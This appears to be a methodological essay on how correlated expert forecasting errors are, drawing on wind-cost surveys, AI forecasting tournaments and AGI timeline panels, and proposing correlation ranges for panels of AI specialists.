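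Each expert had also given a low-cost forecast, with only a 10% chance that costs would fall below it. Actual costs fell faster than the vast majority of even these forecasts. Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* describes a similar comparison by a researcher named Gambhir, in which offshore wind costs had fallen much faster than any of the 2014 forecasts included.

The share of a panel that errs in the same direction gives some information about the error correlation, ρ. Suppose that errors are normally distributed and average zero over many questions, and that "the vast majority" means 90%. In a large panel with ρ = 0.1, at least 90% would err in the same direction on only about one question in 8,000. With ρ = 0.4, they would do so on about one question in nine, and with ρ = 0.8, on about half. The wind forecasts are therefore hard to reconcile with a low correlation, unless the experts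 had a constant bias, but they are consistent with any correlation from moderate to very high.

Much of the error may have been hard to avoid. Onshore wind costs had historically fallen by 10–20% with each doubling of installed capacity, but from 2014 to 2019 they fell by 35–46% per doubling. Anyone who extrapolated the historical rate would have been about as wrong as the median expert. Wiser and colleagues suggest that competitive auctions pushed prices down and that turbines grew faster than expected. Cheap finance and falling steel prices also helped. The survey had told experts to ignore such changes, but allowing for them narrows the gap between forecast and actual costs by only about 5% of the cost.

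The experts who did best were more optimistic than their colleagues and gave wider ranges. The optimists were almost bound to do better, since nearly everyone was too pessimistic. For someone choosing a panel, the finding about wider ranges is more useful, as is the finding that people who knew the whole onshore industry did better than specialists in single components. The type of organisation an expert worked for had no statistical relationship with accuracy, so balancing the panel between manufacturers, developers and academics would not have prevented the error.

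In 2020 a second survey, of 140 experts, produced cost forecasts for 2050 that were 43–54% lower than those of 2015, depending on the type of wind power. The experts had started from lower costs but expected about the same percentage reductions as before. For onshore wind, these reductions implied that costs would fall 13% with each doubling of capacity, close to the old historical rate but far below the recent one. If costs had kept falling as fast as they did from 2014 to 2019, the new panel's forecasts would have been too high, as the old panel's were.

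Cost forecasts may be more accurate when experts rate a technology's characteristics instead of predicting its costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs. They then estimated its likely rate of cost reduction from the records of technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This is promising, but all three technologies were already well known, and the raters may have remembered which ones had become cheap.

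### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-documented test of AI forecasts began in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some specialized in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and others were superforecasters with good records on short-term questions. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Some of the similarity between the two groups' forecasts may therefore have come from the tournament itself.

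By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that occurred, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
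| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Any probability below 100% for something that happened is too low, so the direction of these errors proves nothing. Their size is more informative, because forecasters with a good sense of the pace of AI would have given some of these four results more than 50%, and neither group did so for any of them.

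The Olympiad result surprised both groups most, and the QuALITY score surprised them least. The two groups' probabilities, converted to points on a standard normal scale, have a correlation of 0.98.

That figure is a poor guide to how closely individuals' errors correlate, because each column summarises a whole group and averaging removes most of the error particular to each person. If any two participants' errors had a correlation of only 0.4, whichever groups they belonged to, the averages of two groups of eighty would still correlate at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6/80), or 0.98. The 0.98 does mean that someone who had consulted eighty specialists would have learned very little more from eighty superforecasters.

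The specialists were closer to the truth on all four AI results, but over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which did not happen.

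Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not outperform the extrapolated trend. The gain isn't reported in squared errors, so it can't be converted into a value of ρ. The gain does show that the median removed some private error, at least when AI and other questions are pooled.

### The AI panel and the Millennium Prize problems

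The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers since mid-2025, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In August and September 2025 it asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median answers of 277 experts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

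About a year later, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November 2026 and was also found with AI.

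Computer scientists, economists and the panel's other experts gave largely similar forecasts, as did the superforecasters and the public, so choosing people from a different profession would not have helped much. Individual experts disagreed widely, however. A quarter put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

This disagreement allows the use of a formula that Barron and colleagues devised for company analysts, which compares the spread of forecasts with the squared error of their average. If answers at the two quartiles are 40 points apart, the standard deviation is roughly 30 points and the variance about 0.09. If the panel's forecast is taken as 20%, its squared error for 2030 is 0.8², or 0.64, and ρ is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09) = 0.88. If nobody had solved a problem by 2030, the squared error would have been 0.04 and the same forecasts would have given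 ρ = 0.31. A single question is not enough to estimate a typical correlation, and neither is one company in one quarter.

The experts' written reasons help explain the miss. Several forecasters pointed out that AI could solve fewer than 10% of the problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4. Other forecasters argued that the Millennium Prize Problems needed deep new concepts, which existing kinds of AI could not produce. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

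Forecasters who gave high probabilities often relied on a statement by the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. A different company solved it after 20 months, but his estimate was still much closer than the panel's median. Some forecasters discounted the statement, which was reasonable because he had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic.

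Some low forecasts may have been reasonable because forecasters had to predict when the prize would be awarded as well as how AI would progress. The prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award, and many forecasters said that this made an award by 2027, or even 2030, almost impossible. Their low forecasts therefore don't necessarily show that they misjudged mathematical progress.

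A smaller crowd made a similar mistake. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asked when an AI working independently would settle one of the problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. The time needed for publication probably doesn't account for the full nine years.

The panel also underestimated how quickly AI was improving at software engineering. In April and May 2026 it forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate, as measured by the testing organisation METR in the hours a human expert would need. The figure was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and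 the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so more than four fifths of the rise that experts had expected by December had already occurred.

The median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it an even chance by 2028. By December 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This suggests that the experts' date was too late, although the agents may have succeeded less than 80% of the time.

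*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding paper, puts disagreement between experts at about half of the total variation in their forecasts. If the other half is the uncertainty each expert states, the two halves have equal variance, set here to 1. If the experts' ranges are also about right, a typical expert has an expected squared error of 1. Disagreement accounts for all of that error, so ρ is zero.

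If instead the ranges are right only after pooling everyone's distributions, the expected squared error is 2 for the panel's average forecast and 3 for a typical expert, which gives ρ = 0.67. The energy elicitations favour this second assumption, because experts' individual ranges there were much too narrow. But too few of the panel's outcomes are known to decide between the two assumptions.

### Forecasts that were too fast

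Experts sometimes overestimate new technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while specialists had predicted $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The specialists' median forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

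Both groups again erred in the same direction, but this time the specialists were further from the truth. They had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon removal. Their better AI forecasts are therefore not necessarily evidence of better judgement. People who choose to work on a technology may expect more of it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the technology does well.

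*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 breakthroughs predicted by *MIT Technology Review*. Only four exceeded $10 billion in sales over the following 10 to 15 years. An earlier assessment found that more than 40% of the technology forecasts Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 had succeeded, but the two figures are not directly comparable because $10 billion in sales is a demanding test. A magazine looking for breakthroughs is also likely to choose exciting ideas, so its record may be worse than that of a panel asked for probabilities.

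Shifting every technology forecast in the same direction would have improved the wind and AI forecasts but worsened those for hydrogen and carbon removal. Within each field, forecasters erred in the same direction. Someone consulting a panel on another new technology should therefore expect its members to share a large error, but won't know its direction in advance. Subtracting an average bias cannot remove this error, so it belongs in ρ.

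### One trend behind many AI questions

If the tournament's four AI forecasting failures had been unrelated, the probabilities that specialists gave to what happened would multiply to one in 500, and the superforecasters' to one in 32,000. It would then be hard to believe that either group was merely unlucky.

But the same improvement in language models contributed to all four results. At the other extreme, suppose that any progress fast enough for an Olympiad gold medal would also have produced the three benchmark scores. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold medal, which the specialists put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. A well-calibrated panel of specialists would occasionally see an outcome it had rated as unlikely as 8.6%.

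Forecasters know that the questions are linked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewee expects "a big correlation" between AI progress and the spread of self-driving cars. He compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because adoption depends on each city's regulations. A question about adoption may therefore add more new information than one about another benchmark, although AI progress affects both.

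The formula for the effective number of experts also works for questions. If a panel's errors on Q questions have a correlation of r from one question to another, then for estimating the panel's average error they are worth:

Q / [1 + (Q−1)r]

If errors correlate at r = 0.5, twenty AI questions provide as much evidence as 1.9 unrelated ones, and two hundred provide only as much as 1.99. A long list of benchmark forecasts from one survey can therefore provide less evidence about experts' accuracy than a few forecasts on unrelated technologies, or on AI in different decades.

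Related questions can also make experts look more independent than they are. Suppose everyone underestimates the pace of AI, which adds the same error to every answer and contributes 1.0 to each expert's mean squared error. Other shared errors contribute 0.2 and private errors 0.8. If each expert's mean error is left in, the error correlation ρ is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6. Subtracting the mean errors removes the shared underestimate and lowers ρ to 0.2/1.0 = 0.2.

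The higher figure is safer for a panel's next forecasts on AI, because the next surprise may be in the opposite direction, or the experts may already have adjusted.

Surveys in different years help a little, because experts can learn from one surprise before the next, and they do seem to have learned something. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's importance by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals changed their answers little, and 11% of participants lowered theirs by more than one point, so the panel did not all shift together.

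In each of the 2022, 2025 and 2026 forecasts, AI sometimes progressed faster than the typical participant expected. A common shock could explain the first miss, but it is a less convincing explanation for the later ones, because the forecasters had by then seen AI exceed expectations. The repetition suggests that they share a habit of updating too slowly. This evidence is limited, though, because all three sets of forecasts cover the same continuing boom and the institute's posts naturally highlight surprises.

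The shortage of independent questions also makes it hard to identify the best forecasters. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI, so those who expected catastrophe had short-term records similar to those who did not. Even if one side did understand AI better, a handful of linked results might not have shown it.

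### Wording as a shared bias

The way a survey asks a question can move everyone's answers in the same direction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues measured this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

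The combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, 69 years later. These dates are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should have been no later than the date for tasks.

Grace and colleagues assigned the two versions at random, so the gap is hard to attribute to differences between the groups who answered them. If the two questions describe the same event, the two dates are wrong by an average of at least 34.5 years, whatever the true date is. A survey that used only one of the wordings would have the same kind of bias, but its results wouldn't show it.

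The answers also moved together over time. A similar survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT's release, had given 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. After one year of news, the first date was 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier, which suggests that neither was based on much firm evidence.

The format of a question affects forecasts even when the event is the same. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Asking for the year produced earlier forecasts. Two panels using different formats could therefore disagree about AI even if their members held the same views.

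For nearer milestones, the surveyed researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or create a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. AI agents could probably build such a website in 2026, but that doesn't clearly make the forecast wrong, because an even chance by 2028 includes the possibility of success in 2026.

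Reporting can also introduce errors. The AI panel asked its members what percentage of them would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The institute reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), pointed out that these are different quantities. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and so sees no chance of rapid progress, should still answer 15% for "rapid" if they expect 15% of colleagues to choose it. The institute then corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

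The 2026 survey's widely quoted median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence depends on an easily overlooked assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. The term here means roughly AI that outperforms top professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then. Without the assumption, the experts' answers imply an even chance of such agreement only by about 2057.

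A suggested starting value can produce a shared error. The 2015 wind survey supplied a default figure for 2014 costs, and most respondents kept it. Wiser and colleagues suspected that this had anchored the forecasts, so in 2020 they made every expert supply their own baseline.

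## Choosing a correlation range for a panel of AI specialists

Too few long-range forecasts about AI have known outcomes for anyone to measure the error correlation (ρ) of AI specialists directly. Someone who needs a value has to start with one measured in other groups, adjust it, and check it against how much the specialists disagree. Each step is imprecise, so the result should be a low, a central and a high value.

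### Decide what the number is for

Whether to count the common shock depends on how someone will use the panel's answer. A pension fund planning around the date when AI will be able to do most jobs should count it, while a regulator who wants to know whether the specialists have read today's evidence correctly should leave it out.

The wording of the question also affects estimates of ρ. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 attendees of a 2026 meeting on existential risk. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Several respondents said that including physical work had pushed their dates later. If only some panel members consider physical work, the resulting difference between their forecasts looks like private error and makes ρ seem too low.

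### Start from the closest measured groups

The best comparison is a group whose questions resemble the panel's in how far ahead they look and whether the answer already exists. The values have to be on one scale before anyone compares them. The formula for removing a common shock with share s also works in reverse:

ρ with the shock = s + (1 − s) × ρ without it

For the Delft panels, which mostly answered questions about existing facts, the table adds a shock with an assumed share of 40%.

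| Group | ρ without common shock | ρ with common shock |
|---|---|---|
| Delft elicitation panels | 0.41 to 0.57 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Untrained forecasters, Good Judgment Project | at least 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Economists, US growth a year ahead | 0.15 to 0.43 | 0.83 |

A reasonable starting correlation is about 0.5 without the shock and 0.75 with it. The economists' lower figures depend almost entirely on how much of their error came from shocks, so they should count for less than the figures in the other two rows.

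### Adjust for what the panel's members share

Adding 0.1 to ρ for each cause of dependence can raise it above 1. Adjusting the common and private parts of the error separately is safer. If ρ starts at 0.5, both parts can start at 1.

AI specialists read the same test results and company announcements. If they have also seen one another's forecasts, the private part of their error variance should be smaller. On Estimize, seeing other forecasts cut the variance between users by about a fifth. The same reduction here, from 1 to 0.8, raises ρ to 1/1.8, or 0.56. The same concern applies to the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after anonymous feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a recent version that adds generative AI models to the process, which could also expose every member to the same model's mistakes. First-round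 answers are better for judging independence because experts give them before seeing the feedback.

A figure supplied by the organisers can also mislead every forecaster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey of 421 people that gave the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies as $4.7 billion. That figure was partly out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The old baseline explains only part of the miss, since tripling the correct figure would still have given $19.2 billion.

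Recruiting from several professions may do little to offset shared training. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 32 of 408 comparisons between professions showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. A mix of professions is therefore weak grounds for lowering ρ.

**Selection.** People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on its risks and to attend meetings about them. In comments on the safety leaders' survey, one reader objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and then given them memos from prominent members of the same circle. One of the organisers agreed that the effect was real but thought the reader had overstated it. For a panel recruited from one such circle, reducing the private part from 0.8 to 0.4 would raise ρ to 0.71.

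**Lack of feedback.** No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet been clearly proved right or wrong, whereas economists can check their forecasts every quarter, so a habit shared by AI specialists can last for decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats it as an open question whether researchers' earlier dates reflect evidence or an old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away. Adding 0.5 for uncorrected habits raises the common part to 1.5. With the private part at 0.8, the correlation is 1.5/2.3, or 0.65.

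Only the reduction of a fifth comes from a measurement, and the other amounts are judgements. No adjustment is needed for an effect that the starting value already includes. For example, the Good Judgment Project's forecasters read much of the same news, so a starting value taken from them already includes the effect of shared news. If panel members have run their own experiments and answered before seeing anyone else's forecast, ρ should be adjusted downwards instead.

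### Check the result against the panel's spread

The variance between experts reveals the private part of their errors. If V is that variance and E is the expected squared error of a typical expert, then:

ρ = 1 − V/E

Suppose the specialists' dates for an AI milestone have a standard deviation of 10 years, so V is 100. If a typical expert's error is 20 years, E is 400 and ρ is 0.75. If it is 12 years, E is 144 and ρ is 0.31. The typical error can't be much below 10 years, because forecasts this spread out cannot all be close to the same date.

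V is easy to observe, but E has to be estimated because the errors are not yet known. One estimate comes from the experts' own uncertainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance that it would arrive by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. If the distribution is roughly normal, its standard deviation is 19 years. A panel whose dates had a standard deviation of 10 years would then have a ρ of 0.73.

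But experts' stated ranges are often too narrow, and sometimes the panel's own answers prove it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2030 would come from drugs discovered with AI. Disagreement between experts made up 59% of the total variation in the forecasts, and the experts' own uncertainty the other 41%. If each expert's range were right, E would be 41 and V would be 59, which is impossible because E can't be smaller than V.

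In that case, the total variation is a better guide to the panel's error. If the total variation equals the expected squared error of the panel's average forecast, E is 100 + 59 = 159 and ρ is 0.63. The same assumption gives a ρ of 0.67 for the panel's questions as a whole, which would rise to 0.80 if the average forecast's squared error were twice the total variation.

The safety leaders disagreed much less about timing. The middle half of their dates for a 50% chance of AGI ran from 2031 to 2036, which implies a standard deviation of 3.7 years. The median respondent gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033, so a typical individual's uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 4.4 years, or more if the distribution has a long tail of late dates. This gives a ρ of 0.31 if the individual ranges are right and 0.71 if only the pooled distribution is right.

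Comparing panels suggests that even 0.71 could be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, 17 years later than the leaders' median. The two panels used different definitions of AGI, but if both describe roughly the same event, at least one median is wrong by 8.5 years or more. If the leaders' median is wrong by that much, their ρ on this question is at least 0.84.

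For distant dates, the check often works better on the ratio between the times remaining than on the difference in years. Another comment on the leaders' survey compared it with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to after 2120. That range is at least fifteen times as wide as the leaders' in years, but only about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. The researchers' dates were about 21 and 96 years away in 2023, a ratio of 4.6, while the leaders' were 5 and 10 years away, a ratio of 2. Some of the researchers' spread came from the two wordings of the question.

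If the leaders' typical error in the waiting time is a factor of two, ρ is 0.45, and if it is a factor of three, ρ is 0.78. A factor of three is plausible. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers in 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about five years, around 2027, but it could do so within one or two, by 2023 or 2024.

### Clusters of opinion among AI experts

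A single value of ρ for every pair poorly describes a panel divided into camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. Respondents in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that people can always turn off, while those in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

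The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The last row matters most for timelines. If existing methods are not enough, people who assume they are will tend to give dates that are too early.

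But the evidence for two distinct groups is fairly weak. Field found that certain beliefs tend to go together, which would also happen if opinions varied continuously from one extreme to the other. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship programme. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

Collaboration records show a different division. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They separated research on AI safety, which includes long-term catastrophic risk, from research on AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two.

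This makes it plausible that errors correlate more within each field than between them, though Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, not forecasts. The 83% figure also overstates the division, because about half of the authors with at least two papers had work that touched on both fields.

The camps may also change with the question. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used language models to classify 1,943 conclusions speakers had drawn about AI risk. One speaker argued that current risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse rather than systems that are too capable. That counted as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability. A panel balanced on one of these subjects could be one-sided on the other.

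Readers of the leaders' survey proposed a finer division. One named five clusters besides the one invited to the meeting, including academic machine learning, the Pause AI campaign, and the circles around the AI company Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Another guessed that the invited cluster represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. These opinions are informal, but they could help an organiser notice who is missing.

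Until someone measures the clusters directly, the practical approach is to ask each specialist a few questions about what drives their forecast, such as whether existing methods are enough, and to group people by their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a similar plan to look for "schools of thought" in its forecasts.

### Count groups before people

Suppose thirty specialists belong to three groups of ten, with a ρ of 0.7 within groups and 0.3 between them. Each specialist has nine colleagues in the same group and twenty in the others, so the effective number is:

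30 / (1 + 9 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3) = 30/13.3 = 2.3

Enlarging each group from ten people to a hundred leaves the effective number at 2.3. Adding a fourth group of ten raises it to 2.5 if the new group's errors correlate at 0.3 with everyone else's, and to 3.0 if they correlate at 0.1. Adding ten people whose errors are less correlated with the panel's therefore raises the effective number more than adding 270 people to the existing groups.

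If 24 of the thirty specialists belong to one group and the other two groups have three members each, a simple average of all thirty is equivalent to only 1.7 independent experts. Averaging within each group first, then averaging the three results equally, raises this to 2.2. This gain assumes that all the specialists are equally accurate, and the little evidence available gives no clear reason to favour one group. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

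A between-group correlation of 0.3 is more plausible if errors from common shocks are excluded, because forecasters in every group miss those shocks. If shocks make up half of the error variance, the correlation between groups can fall below 0.5 only if the groups' misjudgements are negatively correlated. With correlations of 0.7 within groups and 0.5 between them, the thirty specialists are equivalent to 1.7 independent experts, and a fourth group would raise that number by less than 0.1.

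### Ranges for three kinds of question

The suggested ranges below are judgements that draw on the measured groups, the adjustments and the spread check.

| Question | ρ: low, central, high | Effective number, 10 experts | Effective number, 40 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores within about a year (shock included) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 2.2, 1.6, 1.2 | 2.4, 1.6, 1.2 |
| Timelines to major AI milestones (shock included) | 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 | 1.8, 1.3, 1.1 | 2.0, 1.3, 1.1 |
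| Questions that may never resolve (shock excluded) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 2.7, 1.8, 1.2 | 3.1, 2.0, 1.2 |

**Near-term benchmark forecasts** resemble short-range economic forecasts, where ρ was about 0.6 for inflation and 0.8 for growth. In both, forecasters can see the recent trend and soon learn how they did. In the survey that Epoch AI examined, four of the benchmarks had percentage scores, and the median forecasts for them were wrong by 1, 7, 13 and 20 points, a root-mean-square error of about 12. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 8 points around the median, ρ would be about 0.7. At 12 points it would be 0.5, and at 20 points 0.3. An organiser can easily calculate the real spread, and should replace the central value with the resulting ρ once several dozen questions have resolved.

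For timelines, the starting value of 0.75 already includes shocks. The lack of feedback is a reason to raise it, but the wide disagreement among AI experts is a reason to lower it. Most of the spread checks above that account for overly narrow ranges gave values between 0.63 and 0.84. A panel from a single circle belongs in the upper half of the range. The low value of 0.5 suits a panel that was chosen to include several camps and whose members answered privately.

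Some questions have no outcome that can be used to score forecasts, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, that single outcome is little evidence about whether 5% or 30% was the right probability. The relevant error is a forecast's distance from the probability that the best use of the available evidence would give, so it doesn't include the common shock.

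The Delft panels suggest about 0.5 for such questions. The lack of feedback raises this estimate, but the specialists' strong disagreement lowers it again. The range has to be wide because the spread check cannot narrow it. The safety leaders' estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment averaged 34%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. On this question, ρ would be zero if the best-supported probability were also 34%, 0.59 if it were 5%, and 0.86 if it were 95%.

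Anyone who needs a single figure from a range should average the values of ρ and then calculate the effective number, because the panel's expected squared error rises linearly with ρ but the effective number does not fall linearly. If 0.3 and 0.8 are equally likely for a panel of forty, the average ρ is 0.55 and the effective number is 1.8. Averaging the two effective numbers, 3.1 and 1.2, would give 2.2, which is too high.

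### Keep a separate allowance for shared bias

Forecasters' errors often lean in one direction. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) tested the common assumption that individual judgements scatter evenly around the truth and rejected it, using data from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Subtracting the mean errors before calculating ρ removes this shared bias, so the bias needs a separate allowance.

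Suppose a typical specialist's error in dating a milestone has a standard deviation of 10 years, excluding any bias, and the correlation between specialists' errors, ρ, is 0.75. The average of forty forecasts then has a standard error of 8.7 years. If the panel's forecasts also tend to be 5 years too late, the typical error of the average rises to 10 years. Reporting "8.7 years, plus a possible bias of 5" is more useful than raising ρ to cover both, because better wording or a correction might remove the bias but would not reduce the other error.

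The allowance should cover only biases with an identifiable cause and direction, such as a question format known to produce later dates. Errors whose direction nobody can predict belong in ρ. Assuming that AI forecasts are always too slow would be risky. In the survey for 2025, the median forecast was too low for four of the five benchmarks and for company revenue, but too high for one coding benchmark and for public concern about AI.

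Some estimates of ρ already include the bias, such as those from crowd-size curves and from spread checks that use the total error. Adding an allowance for bias to one of these estimates counts it twice.

### "The experts disagree, so they must be independent"

AI specialists can disagree openly and still have highly correlated errors, because their forecasts can miss in the same direction. If one expects AGI in 2030, another expects it in 2040, and it arrives in 2055, both forecasts are too early, by 25 and 15 years.

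Lahiri and Sheng found that how well disagreement indicates uncertainty depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead people are forecasting. AI timelines are long-range forecasts made in unstable conditions, so disagreement is a poor guide to their uncertainty. According to a comment on the leaders' survey, the personal forecasts of two researchers known for the scenario *AI 2027* had much wider ranges in January 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195, while Eli Lifland's corresponding years were 2028 and 2165. Superintelligence is a later milestone than AGI, but ranges of 168 and 137 years suggest that the five-year spread among the leaders is a poor measure of how wrong they might be.

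More disagreement between experts still implies a lower error correlation if the total error is the same. If the typical error is 20 years, increasing the standard deviation between experts from 10 years to 15 lowers ρ from 0.75 to 0.44. Estimating ρ from disagreement therefore also requires an estimate of how large the total error is likely to be.

### "They agree because they are right"

Experts who are right agree with each other, but agreement alone doesn't raise ρ. If ρ is high because good training has removed most of the experts' private error, a low effective number doesn't mean the experts are bad.

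Some evidence supports the claim that knowledge produces the agreement about AI risk. In Field's survey, people who knew the idea of instrumental convergence (that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on) were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, and it could arise because people who already worry about AI read more about it. Field also randomly assigned participants one of four short texts to read, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that exposure to the arguments explains the division.

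### "No measured group resembles AI specialists"

This is largely true, and it is why the ranges are wide. But someone who refuses to choose a value usually ends up treating forty specialists as forty separate opinions, which amounts to choosing ρ = 0. Forty specialists are worth ten independent ones if ρ is 0.08, and five if ρ is 0.18. Even the unusually low estimates were higher than both values, at about 0.35 for the *Time* forecasters and 0.25 for the British analysts' single problem.

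The objection matters less because the answer doesn't depend heavily on finding the right comparison. Forty specialists are worth 2.4 independent experts if ρ is 0.4, and 1.2 if ρ is 0.8. The uncertainty about ρ is large, but nearly all plausible values imply that a long list of specialists contains few independent opinions.
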